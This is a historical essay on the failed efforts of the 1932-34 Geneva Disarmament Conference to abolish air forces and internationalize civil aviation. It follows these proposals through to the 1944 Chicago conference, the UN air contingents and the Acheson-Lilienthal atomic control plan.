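Canada led the drafting of a response from outside Europe. On 22 March its delegation suggested a joint statement by Canada, India, Japan and the United States, and Washington approved the text six days later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers* for 1933. When the declaration appeared on 3 April, its signatories included Argentina but not India.

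According to Simon's summary, the four governments believed that internationalization or international control of civil aviation outside Europe presented "insuperable difficulties to fair, just and reasonable application" and was therefore unacceptable there. Their answer ruled out both the French Unions and the weaker forms of control that Britain was considering.

The four countries were in different positions. Argentina was far from any major air power, but Japanese aircraft in Korea and Manchuria were close to China and the Soviet Union, so Gibson's argument from geography fitted Japan much less well than the United States. Japan had also announced in March that it would leave the League, so it was unlikely to welcome League control of its airlines.

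The declaration left Europe free to internationalize its own airlines, as France had proposed in November 1932. But it was a serious obstacle to the universal control that Britain wanted as the basis for abolishing air forces. The Soviet Union, for instance, could hardly disband its air force under a European scheme while Japan kept its bombers and national airlines.

According to Simon, no other government had opposed the principle of internationalization or control in such terms. But there was no general agreement on it, because nobody had worked out an effective practical scheme. The Air Committee had lasted less than four weeks, so it had hardly tested whether such a scheme was possible.

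### The MacDonald draft

MacDonald's draft of 16 March was the first to specify many of the details that earlier drafts had left open. It appealed to governments partly because they could see what they would gain and lose. Its text, in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), deals with aviation in eight articles and an annex.

Article 34 abolished bombing from the air, except "for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Under Article 35, a new Permanent Disarmament Commission would immediately begin looking for the best scheme to abolish military aircraft. Abolition would depend on effective supervision of civil aviation. If supervision proved impossible, the Commission would instead work out the minimum number of aircraft each state needed.

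Abolition was a long way off under this procedure. The February inquiry was now the responsibility of the Commission, which did not yet exist. Enough governments would first have to ratify the convention, and the Commission would then have up to three months to hold its first meeting. It would report to a second disarmament conference, which would have to negotiate a new treaty.

In the meantime, states would limit their air forces. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could each have 500 aeroplanes in commission. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Spain and Yugoslavia could each have 200, and other air forces between 25 and 150. Every listed state could keep another 25 percent in immediate reserve. States would have to remove half their surplus aircraft from service by the end of June 1936 and the rest by the end of the five-year convention.

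The draft banned military aeroplanes over three tons unladen, apart from troop carriers and flying boats. Britain would have had to destroy its Heyford bombers, but it could have kept its large troop carriers, which crews could easily load with bombs.

Under the draft, states without military aircraft would remain without them. The draft applied equality of rights to armies, allowing Germany and France 200,000 soldiers each at home, but not to air forces. Germany would have no military aircraft, while France and its allies Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia could together have 1,400, not counting reserves.

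The bombing ban would have been permanent, and no state could have suspended it. Most of the draft's other limits would have lasted only five years, and a state could have suspended them earlier if it went to war or thought that changed circumstances threatened its security. A government could therefore have legally built more bombers during a crisis while still bound by the ban on bombing. The draft also reversed the order of the July resolution, which had made the ban depend on agreed measures to enforce it.

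Annex II set out the rules for civil aviation. Governments would not allow anyone to build civil aircraft for eventual use in war, or with features intended to make military equipment easier to install. They would report the weights of all their civil aircraft every year. They would also accept rules on airline subsidies and staffing much like those in the 1930 draft convention, and promise not to prescribe military training for crews.

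Large aircraft would have needed further paperwork. If *x* had been five tons or less, Germany would have had to tell the League each time it licensed a Ju 52 for Luft Hansa, certify that the aircraft had no forbidden features, and supply its weight, purpose, usual route and home station. League representatives could have inspected the aircraft at any reasonable time. If they had suspected a violation, the League would have complained to Germany, which would have had to suspend or cancel the licence during the investigation.

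The annex would have given other states a record of each country's aircraft, exposing crude preparations for war and making it harder to hide the size of an airline. An explanatory note reasonably compared the system to the shipping registers maintained by Lloyd's. Each country would have kept its aircraft, with no limit on the number or size of airliners.

In November 1932 Britain had asked whether effective international control was possible. On 18 May 1933 MacDonald told the Commons that Annex II set out the government's policy on civil aviation (Hansard 1933). The annex explained that measures had to be worldwide to be effective, so they had to interfere as little as possible with existing organizations to be generally acceptable. Britain kept its proposal worldwide by asking governments to accept much less.

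### The exception for police bombing

The exception in Article 34 covered what was then called "police bombing", meaning air attacks on rebels or tribes in remote territory that the attacking government controlled. Britain did this on the north-west frontier of India and in Iraq, which raised the question of why it should keep a weapon it wanted everyone else to give up.

The Dutch delegate, V. H. Rutgers, asked on 27 May 1933 whether the exception belonged in an international convention at all, since policing was an internal matter. Removing it might have avoided the appearance of endorsing colonial bombing, but a state that bombed its own subjects would still have needed bombs, aircraft and trained crews, and other states would have had only its promise not to use them in a war.

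Eden told the Commons on 5 July that there was no question of letting the conference fail over the exception. If it became the only thing preventing a convention, he said, the situation would be very different. He seemed to be hinting that Britain would give way in the end, but he was not offering to do so yet. The negotiations never got far enough to test this.

Christian Lange of Norway, the Air Committee's vice-chairman, took up the question for the Bureau that November. He proposed a new Article 34 without the police exception, under which states would also prohibit all preparation and training for bombing. His report in the conference documents shows how many other conditions governments had attached to the ban:

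- The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a complete ban without reservations.
- Japan would accept it only if other states abolished aircraft carriers.
- France supported it but saw limited value in discussing air forces separately from other arms.
- Italy accepted the British plan in general and would not discuss amendments.

The exception was therefore only one of several obstacles. Removing it would have answered the Dutch question but not the Japanese or French ones.

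Lange also asked about civil aviation. France wanted governments to declare their building programmes in advance and inspectors to visit aircraft factories as well as finished aircraft. This would have corrected a serious weakness in Annex II, but Lange had no chance to discuss it with the other delegations.

Several delegations, including France, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States, liked the idea of another conference, perhaps in 1935, to negotiate the total abolition of air forces. Japan and the United States had rejected international control outside Europe only seven months earlier. They could support a conference on abolition without accepting the condition that Britain and France attached to it. Lange saw no point in negotiating further and submitted only a progress report.

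The police exception reappeared in May 1934, when Henderson took a new plan to ban bombing to the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, who was not impressed. According to Time, the plan allowed police bombing in frontier regions such as north-west India and Morocco, as well as bomb attacks on submarines.

### Germany leaves

Germany had left the conference by the time Lange reported. The General Commission had given the MacDonald draft a first reading and adjourned in June 1933. Over the summer Britain and France moved towards a longer convention in two stages, in which the heavily armed states would begin to reduce their forces only after several years of supervision. Simon presented a version of this plan in Geneva on 14 October, and Germany announced the same day that it was leaving both the conference and the League.

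The plan would have made Germany wait for equality while other states watched how it behaved. France wanted that trial period because it believed Germany was already rearming. An air agreement was still legally possible after Germany left, but France was unlikely to disband its bombers under a treaty that did not cover German aviation.

The other delegations turned to private diplomacy, and in December Lord Allen of Hurtwood urged the British government to lead a new attempt to abolish air forces and internationalize civil aviation (Papers Past's *Disarmament in the Air*). But the discussion was shifting from how to abolish air forces to how large Germany's should be. A British memorandum of January 1934 proposed that Germany go without military aircraft for two more years while the Permanent Disarmament Commission studied abolition. If the Commission had not decided on abolition by then,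 Germany could start building military aircraft.

In its reply of 16 April, Germany refused to wait. It wanted short-range defensive aircraft immediately, numbering up to 30 percent of its neighbours' combined air forces or half of the French aircraft in France and North Africa, whichever was lower. If France had kept the 500 aircraft in the MacDonald draft, Germany could have had at most 250. Germany promised that this force would not include bombers, but wanted equality with the main air powers after ten years.

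France answered the next day that Germany, whether on purpose or not, had made further negotiation impossible by adopting a budget with very large increases for its army, navy and air services. France wanted to return to the conference but considered Germany's return to the League essential.

On 8 June 1934 the General Commission adopted a French resolution that told the Air Committee to resume its study of the questions from July 1932 "forthwith". Committees on security and on guarantees of execution met within ten days, as Eden told the Commons (Hansard (1934)). The chairman of the Air Committee decided to wait for talks between the main powers, so he did not call a meeting.

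### When the conference ended

Nobody formally closed the conference, which is why sources give different dates for its end. A petition presented to the Commons in March 1937 asked members to reopen discussions "suspended in 1933" and prepare for international ownership of civil aviation (Hansard). A New Zealand government report held by the National Library of New Zealand dates the last work to the spring of 1935. Both dates make sense for different parts of the conference:

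| Body | Last meeting before work stopped |
|---|---|
| Air Committee | 17 March 1933 |
| General Commission | 11 June 1934 |
| Bureau | 20 November 1934 |
| Committee on the arms trade and arms manufacture | 13 April 1935 |

The last date comes from the U.S. Department of State's *The Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments, Geneva*. The first date matters most for civil aviation because no conference body studied the subject in detail after the Air Committee stopped.

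Supporters kept asking the British government to resume negotiations. On 5 June 1935 Mander reminded Eden that the plan to abolish air forces, internationalize airlines and create an air police was still before the Air Committee, and said he wanted Britain to ask for the conference to meet. Eden replied that this would serve no useful purpose until an understanding allowed all the principal powers to take part (Hansard (1935)). By then Germany had announced that it had an air force.

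Labour's George Benson asked in April 1936 when the government would propose a meeting of the Air Committee. Sassoon referred him to the answer he had just given, which was that no progress was possible at present, even on supervision. In February 1937 Viscount Cranborne, by then a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that the government was considering what the Bureau might discuss when it met in May (Hansard (1937)).

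## Explaining the failure

After the conference collapsed, participants published accounts of what went wrong, and historians later compared these with government archives. Most of their disagreement is about why disarmament in general failed. Three different aviation schemes failed at Geneva: a worldwide bargain to abolish air forces and control airlines, the League military force in the Tardieu plan, and a union of European airlines. The general explanations don't apply equally to all three, because an obstacle that defeated one scheme might have mattered little to another.

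### Whom historians have blamed

British writers of the 1930s mostly blamed France. Major-General A. C. Temperley, who had advised the British delegation, and the chronicler John Wheeler-Bennett made the best-known case, which Davies summarizes. It centers on April 1932, when the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, made an offer to MacDonald and the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson. Germany would have up to 200,000 soldiers serving half as long as before, and would continue to forgo "offensive" weapons if all other countries gave them up too. Both men thought this could be the basis of a settlement. Tardieu, by then prime minister, sent word on 28 April that laryngitis prevented him from coming to discuss it. Brüning went home without an agreement and lost office a month later.

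The French historian Maurice Vaïsse defended France in *Sécurité d'abord* (1981). Germany had invaded the country twice since 1870, France had no sea to protect it, and its allies had withdrawn their guarantee. French governments lasted nine months on average, and most parties would accept disarmament only with more security. In November 1931, 700 members of the Croix de Feu, a nationalist veterans' movement, broke up an international disarmament meeting in Paris and assaulted the foreign guests on the platform. The police did not intervene until the end.

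In the 1990s, Dick Richardson and Carolyn Kitching shifted much of the blame to Britain, arguing that MacDonald's government wanted to use the conference to legitimize British rearmament. Davies accepts much of their criticism and goes beyond Vaïsse by arguing that France conceded more than any other great power.

To show this, Davies compares governments' opening and final positions. France began by demanding British and American guarantees, the transfer of weapons to the League, and permanent restrictions on Germany. By September 1933 it had dropped all three demands and was ready to destroy its heavy weapons and cut its army to 200,000 if a four-year trial of supervision came first. Britain and the United States had hardly changed their positions.

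This method makes any government that asks for a great deal at the start look more conciliatory, since it can later give up demands it never expected to win. But accepting that Germany might one day have equal forces was a real concession for France. The demands France dropped included the international airline and air force. Edouard Daladier's government relied on supervision instead, partly under the influence of its air minister, Pierre Cot. France was therefore most conciliatory on disarmament after it had largely stopped pressing for internationalization.

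### Whether the French plan was only a tactic

On 6 January 1932, four weeks before the conference opened, Louis Aubert sent the French premier a private note about the plan he was helping to devise. Aubert called its central idea, common action against aggressors, "unreal", but he thought the plan was "real as a tactic" because the conference had a "demagogic and theatrical reality" in which delegations manoeuvred to win public opinion with simple ideas. Davies, who found the note in Tardieu's papers, thinks it supports Temperley's charge that the planners did not mean to disarm at all.

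Palayret, in a thesis on France and Italy, uses French military records to reach a similar conclusion about the February plan. The general staff removed or weakened whatever it disliked. Generals Gamelin and Weygand thought a truly international force was utopian, so it became a minor part of the plan. The staff also replaced the idea of abolishing bombers with complicated limits on their use. France would get its security if other governments accepted the plan, and a good excuse to keep its weapons if they refused.

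The plan's treatment of airlines fits this reading. According to the French text in *Defining International Aggression*, the internationalization of civil aviation was the "necessary condition" of the proposals that followed. France would not have to hand over any bombers until other countries had agreed to give up their large airliners, an arrangement Palayret considers plainly unworkable.

If the plan was only a tactic, France should have kept it vague, attached conditions that others would refuse, and lost interest once it had served its purpose. The first two predictions fit February 1932 well. The detailed memorandum on airlines in April fits the theory less well, although writing a memorandum takes little effort. The revised plan of November is much harder to explain as a tactic, because it caused serious trouble for the government at home.

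Joseph Paul-Boncour, the war minister in the centre-left government that took office in June, proposed that the countries of continental Europe keep only militias without offensive weapons. Weygand protested that this would leave France defenceless and called it "salon bolshevism". Tardieu attacked the new plan in the press for abandoning the essentials of his own. Paul-Boncour's willingness to quarrel with the high command suggests that he was not only trying to impress the audience at Geneva.

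French officials were still thinking about blame when they predicted, in a note of 4 October 1932, that if France offered no plan, world opinion would hold it responsible for the conference's failure. But they also expected failure to lead to German rearmament and then to "catastrophe", so they had both a tactical and a sincere reason to make a better offer.

British officials could be just as cynical. Three days before MacDonald presented his draft, Foreign Office staff described it as a demonstration "for internal consumption". At the start of the conference, MacDonald thought it "not very material" whether other nations believed Britain's claim to have disarmed already, as long as the British public heard it. If Aubert's note shows that France was insincere, these remarks show that Britain was too.

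Aubert was one of several advisers, and his note was about common action against aggressors, not airlines. It helps explain why France proposed the plan, but not why other governments rejected it. They could have tested France's sincerity by accepting the plan, which would have publicly committed France to it. Vaïsse calls the plan a half-failure that backfired on France. It put security at the top of the agenda but only postponed the discussion of disarmament.

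### The guarantees Britain and America would not give

The Tardieu plan depended on states promising to fight for one another. On 15 December 1931, seven weeks before Tardieu announced it, the British Cabinet decided to offer no guarantees in Europe beyond those it had given at Locarno. Richardson and Kitching argue that this decision "effectively killed the conference before it had started".

Scovill's 1972 thesis, *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, which is based on Cabinet papers, describes a March 1932 memorandum in which Simon told his colleagues that the conference could not succeed without France, and that France would not support it without further security. Simon saw no way to offer any, because the British public would not commit itself in advance to unknown contingencies and the Dominions strongly disapproved. On 5 April, a ministerial committee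 agreed that Britain should accept no new engagements "in the name of security".

The Americans expected to do even less. President Hoover told his delegation on 5 January 1932 that its role would naturally be "an inactive one", according to a record of the White House meeting cited by Davies. He reasoned that treaties already limited the American navy and that the army was as small as it could safely be. The United States was willing to consult other governments if a state broke the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war. In May 1933 its delegate Norman Davis added that it would not impede European sanctions against an aggressor.

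Davies treats Davis's statement as an attempt to disguise the lack of movement. This seems a little harsh. A European blockade could have led to clashes with American ships, so a promise to stand aside had some value, though it fell far short of the help France wanted.

There was still no convention after France stopped asking for guarantees, which suggests that their absence was not the main obstacle. In November 1932 France asked Britain and the United States only to consult, which both had already indicated they would do. Its plan limited mutual assistance beyond the Covenant to the European continent. The American diplomat Theodore Marriner found the proposal "somewhat obscure", and few people in either government recognized how much France had given up. By September 1933 France was asking for no guarantee at all.

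The refusal was enough to defeat the original League force, which needed British ships and squadrons, but it explains the fate of the later proposals less well. An early guarantee might have made France more flexible while Brüning was still in office, but nobody can know whether France would have moved quickly enough.

### Britain, its bombers and its airline

Critics on the British left blamed the air minister, Lord Londonderry. Konni Zilliacus, writing as "Vigilantes" in 1935, argued that Londonderry had wrecked the effort to outlaw bombing. Noel Baker later claimed that Baldwin and Simon wanted to abolish national air forces and that Londonderry had defeated them. Scovill set out to check these accusations against the Cabinet records.

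The Air Ministry certainly disliked the idea. Even before the conference opened, a Cabinet committee had concluded that abolishing military aircraft would make the country with the largest civil fleet supreme in the air. It was certain that this country would not be Britain. On 8 April Londonderry gave the Cabinet figures for a world in which only bombers had disappeared:

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
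| Other military aircraft | 150 | 1,021 |
| Civil aircraft | 35 | 269 |

Londonderry calculated that these French aircraft could drop 210 tons of bombs on London in a day. His figure assumes that every aircraft, including the fighters, could make the trip, carrying an average of about 160 kg. In June the home secretary, Sir Herbert Samuel, reported an estimate given to his air raid committee that a war with France would bring 100 tons of bombs on the first day and 5,000 casualties. Londonderry's total, for a France without bombers, was more than twice as high. He was probably giving a theoretical maximum, which suited his argument.

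France had nearly eight civil aircraft for every British one, so Britain had reason to welcome a scheme that would take large airliners out of French hands. The historian David Carlton, whose study of British policy on civil aviation Holman cites, drew attention to Britain's weakness in numbers. But Scovill found that the leaders of the air service also feared France would have too much influence over an international airline. The Conservative MP Harold Balfour objected that Britain could not give up the right to develop civil flying "on our own lines".

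Zaidi's chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* argues that British plans for international aviation reflected national enthusiasm for aircraft and British strength in the air, as well as fear of bombing. Pride in flying encouraged both the internationalists, who thought aviation was so powerful that it should belong to the world, and the Air Ministry, which thought it was too valuable to give away.

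The Cabinet nevertheless came closer to internationalization than anyone outside it knew. On 11 May 1932 it asked Simon to draw up proposals for abolishing military and naval aviation and restricting civil flying. Simon produced a draft convention whose title included "the Internationalisation of Civil Aviation". When ministers and Dominion representatives met to discuss it on 6 June, Baldwin told them the proposals were originally his. He had therefore already raised the idea in private when he made his guarded remarks to the Commons that November.

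The meeting was divided. Samuel and the Lord Privy Seal, Lord Snowden, supported the plan. So did the ministers for the army and navy, although their departments expected to need more troops and perhaps more cruisers if they lost their aircraft. Sir Samuel Hoare, by then responsible for India, thought a full study would show that controlling civil aviation was impracticable. Canada had already called the French airline proposals unfeasible, and its representative thought the arguments were mostly against the British plan too. South Africa wanted to keep a squadron for internal policing. Londonderry said that Simon's ideas on civil aviation were not politically feasible. In an earlier paper he had warned that long negotiations would place the Royal Air Force under a "kind of suspended death sentence".

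Scovill concludes that Londonderry's opinions had wide and deep support in the government. This is convincing about civil aviation but less so about the abolition of air forces, since two of the three service ministers were prepared to accept abolition that day. But Simon had insisted that rejecting any part of the plan would destroy its chances at Geneva, so doubts about civil aviation were enough to endanger the rest.

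The policy Britain published a month later was much weaker. The Spectator (1932) called it ambiguous, because the government said it would go to any length to protect civilians from bombing but would not agree to abolish bombers.

Imperial policing was a genuine motive for keeping bombers. In December 1932 the British ambassador in Baghdad, Sir Francis Humphrys, warned that a ban on bombing would paralyse the air force in Iraq. Simon then suggested an exception for "outlying places", which went into the MacDonald draft in slightly different words. Richardson says the exception made the British "the laughing stock of Geneva". The New Zealand newspaper article *Aerial Armament* (1933) blamed the mockery on foreigners who did not bear Britain's burdens on the Indian frontier.

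The exception was probably not the main obstacle, because France and the United States did not oppose it at first. In June 1932 their delegations privately agreed with the British that limits on bombing need not apply to raids and disturbances in colonies. By November 1933 both Simon and Londonderry were suggesting that Britain drop the exception, and the negotiations did not revive, though this is imperfect evidence because Germany had already left. The exception also concerned the use of bombers, so removing it would not have settled who should own the airlines.

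### What Germany and Italy wanted

If Germany wanted only equality, it should have accepted an air treaty that bound everyone alike, but if it was determined to rearm, it should have rejected any treaty with effective inspection. Before 1933 there was evidence for both motives. Brüning's offer fits a desire for equality. But the French delegation had a dossier on German breaches of the Versailles treaty, including forbidden weapons and too many non-commissioned officers, and threatened several times to publish it.

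Inequality alone is enough to explain German opposition to the Tardieu plan, which would have left Germany without an air force. The November plan offered Germany more, since every continental army would have become a militia. But the heavy weapons reserved for international use would have stayed in the countries they came from, under an international commission, and far more of them would have been in France than in Germany.

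By 28 November 1933 British intelligence had counted 234 German military aircraft, with 65 more under construction and enough on order to bring the total to 400 by the end of 1934. These figures show that Hitler's government was serious about rearming in the air, but they are much weaker evidence of what Brüning would have accepted 18 months earlier.

Italy supported equality for Germany mainly because it would weaken France. Its foreign minister, Dino Grandi, told Mussolini on 27 February 1932 that the French plan was "diabolical", because it would turn a disarmament conference into one on sanctions and the definition of an aggressor. Italy proposed to abolish bombers and other offensive weapons instead of giving them to the League. Palayret's sources suggest that Italy's generals were not hoping for general disarmament. In January the war minister, Pietro Gazzera, had advised that the conference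 should reduce the strength of France and its allies but let Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria arm. In July Mussolini predicted that the conference would produce nothing concrete.

Commercial interests do not explain these positions well. Italian manufacturers would have gained work if the Union had shared out aircraft orders in proportion to subsidies, yet Italy opposed internationalization. German manufacturers would have lost work, which fits Germany's lack of enthusiasm for the idea, but Germany had stronger political reasons for it.

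Luft Hansa's interests were hard to separate from those of the future German air force. Erhard Milch, one of the airline's directors, became Hermann Göring's deputy at the new air ministry in 1933. Palayret lists both men as participants in secret talks with the Italian air minister, Italo Balbo, that began in 1931 and led to a contract in the spring of 1933. Internationalization would have deprived Germany of an airline whose management was already involved in rebuilding its air power.

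### Distance and technical difficulty

Governments outside Europe had little to gain from internationalizing their airlines. The United States would have given up control over a large domestic industry, mainly in return for a safer Europe. Canada depended on aircraft for many kinds of work across a vast territory. The British Air Staff predicted that countries with fast-growing aviation would refuse to let a treaty restrict it.

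This explanation fits the April 1933 declaration against international control outside Europe, except for Japan, which had political reasons to refuse. The explanation is clearly limited, because the four governments did not object to a scheme for Europe.

The difficulty of drawing a technical line was probably less important than it looks in the minutes. If it had been decisive, governments would have agreed on everything else and failed only to choose a weight, but they never got that far. The great powers had already accepted an arbitrary line at the Washington naval conference of 1922 because they wanted the treaty. They limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, although a ship of 9,900 tons is about as dangerous as one of 10,100.

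International ownership also made errors in setting the limit less serious. If the limit had been too low, the Union would have had to run some harmless aircraft, which was inconvenient but not dangerous. A limit that was too high would have mattered more, but governments could have lowered it later. Londonderry complained of the conference's "disastrous policy" of sending every hard question to a sub-committee. Governments that could not agree on German equality or French security could still discuss technical questions such as horsepower.

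### How much time there was

The proposals were making no progress even before Hitler's appointment on 30 January 1933, so his appointment, though the simplest explanation, does not adequately explain their failure. This lack of progress is why Wheeler-Bennett considered the conference moribund by July 1932, and Scovill agrees. Temperley was more hopeful and saw a last chance in March 1933, when MacDonald presented his draft. Davies thinks that once Brüning had fallen, Germany was unlikely to accept any agreement that did not let it rearm at once.

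The timing was worse for aviation than for disarmament in general. France made its more generous offer in mid-November 1932, while Germany was boycotting the conference. On 11 December Germany agreed to return, but Hitler took office only 50 days later, and the conference reconvened the day after that. The Air Committee therefore did all its work with Hitler in power.

After that, the British Cabinet turned to defence. In July 1934 it expected Germany to have more than 500 military aircraft in 1935, and it approved 41½ new squadrons, costing £20 million over five years. Hitler made an agreement much harder to reach, but he cannot be the reason governments had wasted the year before he took power.

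### Which obstacles were enough

The table gives a judgment on whether each obstacle could have defeated each scheme by itself.

| Obstacle | Worldwide bargain | League force in the Tardieu plan | European airline union |
|---|---|---|---|
| French tactics | No | No | No |
| Refusal of security guarantees | Until November 1932 | Yes | No |
| British distrust of an international airline | Yes | Yes | Probably |
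| Police bombing | No | No | No |
| German demand for equality | No | Yes | Only if France kept its bombers |
| German rearmament under Hitler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal by states outside Europe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disagreement over weight limits | No | No | No |

The League force was the least likely of the three to succeed. It required Britain to make commitments that the Cabinet had already ruled out and Germany to accept inferiority. Because every state had to ratify the convention first, a single refusal could have stopped it.

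The worldwide bargain had more open support, but it failed as soon as the United States and Japan refused international control of their airlines. Jonathan Griffin, secretary of the committee that drew up the World Airways scheme, accused the British government of pretending that other nations would not accept internationalization. He was wrong about the four governments outside Europe that had rejected it, but he had a better case about Europe, where Britain never put forward a scheme of its own to see whether others would accept it.

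Britain's distrust was an obstacle to all three schemes because France wanted every great European air power to take part. It might have been easier to overcome than the other obstacles, since some of the most senior British ministers were willing to consider internationalization in June 1932. French willingness to compromise, or a voting rule that prevented any one country from dominating the airline, might have won over more of them.

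### Whether Europe could have acted alone

In November 1932 the French government told the League of Nations that it would be "vain" to try to solve every problem with "a plan of universal application". A union of European airlines did not need American or Japanese consent. Each of the main European powers could also have gained from it, at least on paper. France would have had less to fear from German airliners, and Britain from French ones. Germany could have traded its control of Luft Hansa for the abolition of national bombers. Italy might have received more aircraft orders.

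The union would still have required the right governments to be in office together, but the German, British and French governments were each most open to a bargain when at least one of the others was not. German policy was at its most moderate under Brüning, who fell on 30 May 1932. Simon's memorandum proposing the abolition of air forces was dated only four days earlier, and ministers did not meet to discuss it until 6 June. It was November before Paul-Boncour produced a French plan that Germany might have considered, and by then Germany was absent and the British were asking for worldwide control.

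A European scheme therefore seems to have been possible in principle but never likely. The best chance would have been in the spring of 1932, if France had made its November offer then and Britain had responded with the Baldwin proposals. Even so, Italy would probably have resisted giving the League more power, and Brüning might not have stayed in office long enough to ratify an agreement.

Any union would also have had to deal with Hitler within a year. Taking over German airliners would not have stopped the aircraft factories. Requiring the union's approval to build large aircraft might have exposed some of the bomber programme sooner, but only if inspectors could enter the factories and other governments were willing to act on what they found.

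## What was tried again in 1944 and 1946

In January 1944 Australia and New Zealand agreed to seek an international authority to run the world's main air routes. They took the proposal to Chicago, where representatives of 54 nations met from 1 November to 7 December that year (ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Conference*). The Soviet Union did not attend.

Neither government can have been very hopeful. In September, the Australian Government's cable *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944) noted that the United States, the Soviet Union and apparently China all opposed the idea. Australia had already prepared a fallback plan for air services between British Commonwealth countries.

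### An airline for the main routes

The Australian air minister, Arthur Drakeford, explained the scheme in his opening speech, which a New Zealand newspaper reported in *Aviation Conference* (1944). The authority would be part of the planned world security organization, and would own the aircraft and fly prescribed international routes on behalf of all nations. Each country would keep its domestic airlines and could arrange secondary routes with its neighbours. Drakeford warned that delay would create vested interests in many countries.

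Delegates at Geneva had tried to identify dangerous aircraft by weight. The 1944 proposal instead divided aircraft by route, which was far easier to apply but gave less protection. Suppose a large country has 300 airliners and flies 100 of them on the main international routes, while a small country has 25 and flies 20 of them on those routes. The large country starts with 12 times as many airliners. After both hand over their international fleets, it has 40 times as many, 200 against 5.

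The security argument was also weaker than in 1932, because nobody at Chicago proposed abolishing air forces, and converted airliners mattered little beside thousands of bombers. New Zealand's delegate, D. G. Sullivan, relied more on the danger of rivalry, saying competition in aviation would yet cause another war (Press Association's *World Aviation*, 1944).

Adolf Berle, the assistant secretary of state who led the American delegation, called international control a "splendid dream" but wanted countries to exchange landing rights by agreement. The United States would support an international body with power over technical matters but only a consultative role in economic ones. Berle acknowledged that the United States had almost the only supply of transport aircraft, and offered to sell them to countries that granted others friendly passage. These terms would also open foreign airports to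 American airlines.

Britain wanted national airlines to operate under an authority with real powers over fares, capacity and competition. Zaidi's chapter *Wings for Peace* (2021) argues that commercial interests shaped both the British and American positions. A strong regulator would have protected British aviation from American expansion, while most American internationalists agreed with their country's aviation industry that regulation should be minimal.

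The conference debated the Australian and New Zealand proposal on 8 November. Brazil moved an amendment that endorsed international ownership as an objective but declared it premature. Afghanistan and, to general surprise, France spoke for the original proposal. According to Drakeford's cable home, *Drakeford to Forde* (1944), the amendment passed on a voice vote, with several states besides Australia and New Zealand dissenting. The New York Times reported that only those two had voted against it. Drakeford was there, but he had a reason to make the proposal sound popular.

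France then suggested trying international ownership on a single main route, to convince the world that it was practical. The chairman ruled this out of order. A trial would have shown whether a jointly owned airline could run efficiently, while doing little harm to national airlines. It would have shown much less about security, since one route needs few aircraft.

### What governments agreed instead

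The Chicago Convention kept airlines national. Its first article recognizes that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace (*Convention between the United States of America and other governments*, 1944), a phrase also used in the 1919 convention. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft.

The conference also set up a provisional organization in Montreal, which became the permanent International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1947. By mid-1946 its technical divisions had drafted standards for airworthiness, radio, weather reports, air traffic control, maps, search and rescue, accident investigation and crew licensing. The New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946) reports that member states were already applying these standards widely.

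Commercial rights were much harder to agree on. A committee spent nine months on a draft agreement and seemed close to success when Britain and the United States announced a separate deal, the Bermuda Agreement. The United States then refused any general agreement without extensive "fifth freedom" rights, which let an airline carry passengers between two foreign countries on a route that begins or ends in its home country. It also refused to give any international body mandatory powers. New Zealand and most other members thought even the draft did too little to protect national airlines.

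According to the New Zealand delegation, Britain became the first major state to officially support international ownership at the same meeting, though the delegation seems to have overlooked France. Britain had a Labour government by then, and its delegate described an organization that owned and operated the main routes as the most effective means of developing them in an orderly way. But Britain would accept a code of rules until enough other countries agreed. In 1947 the New Zealand Government still hoped that more countries would come to support international ownership.

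The Soviet Union had not joined, and members had left a council seat open for it. The United States wanted to fill the seat, while Britain, Australia and New Zealand wanted to keep waiting. The assembly voted 20 to 18 to fill it and gave it to Ireland. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970. The other members could benefit from common radio procedures without it, but a scheme to prevent the misuse of aircraft could hardly have left out one of the strongest air powers.

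### Air contingents for the United Nations

The proposal for a League air force was also revived. Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, signed in June 1945, requires members to hold national air force contingents "immediately available" for joint enforcement action. This requirement was close to Lord Cecil's suggestion of 1922 and to the earmarked aircraft in the Tardieu plan. Zaidi's chapter *Air Power for a United Nations* (2021) traces it to the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks plan for the organization and finds that its supporters had mixed motives. Some Americans wanted peacetime work for an aircraft industry that had expanded during the war, and some British supporters hoped that Britain and the United States would police the world together.

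The Charter left the size of the contingents to later agreements between the Security Council and individual members. No member ever concluded one, so the contingents never existed. Even if they had, each of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed their use, so the force could have acted against small countries but not against the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain, which had the largest air forces.

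### From airliners to uranium

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 turned attention to atomic energy. Zaidi argues in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that internationalists based their response to the new weapon on earlier thinking about aeroplanes and bombing. In both cases they believed that nobody could ban a technology with such large civil benefits, so an international body of experts should control it. Some of the same organizations were involved. Zaidi's chapter *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021) finds that in Britain David Davies's New Commonwealth Society and the United Nations Association did more to spread the idea of international control than the atomic scientists' groups.

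This is good evidence of continuity among campaigners, but weaker evidence that the American officials who wrote the first detailed atomic plan copied the airline schemes, because those officials based their case on the properties of uranium and plutonium.

That plan was *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the committee responsible for it. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of it. They first studied inspection and unanimously concluded that it could not be enough by itself.

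Their first reason was that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy involved much the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a government meant to do with its material. The work would also be enormous, with about 300 inspectors needed for one uranium separation plant. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and the consultants doubted that talented scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fail to recognize new methods of evasion.

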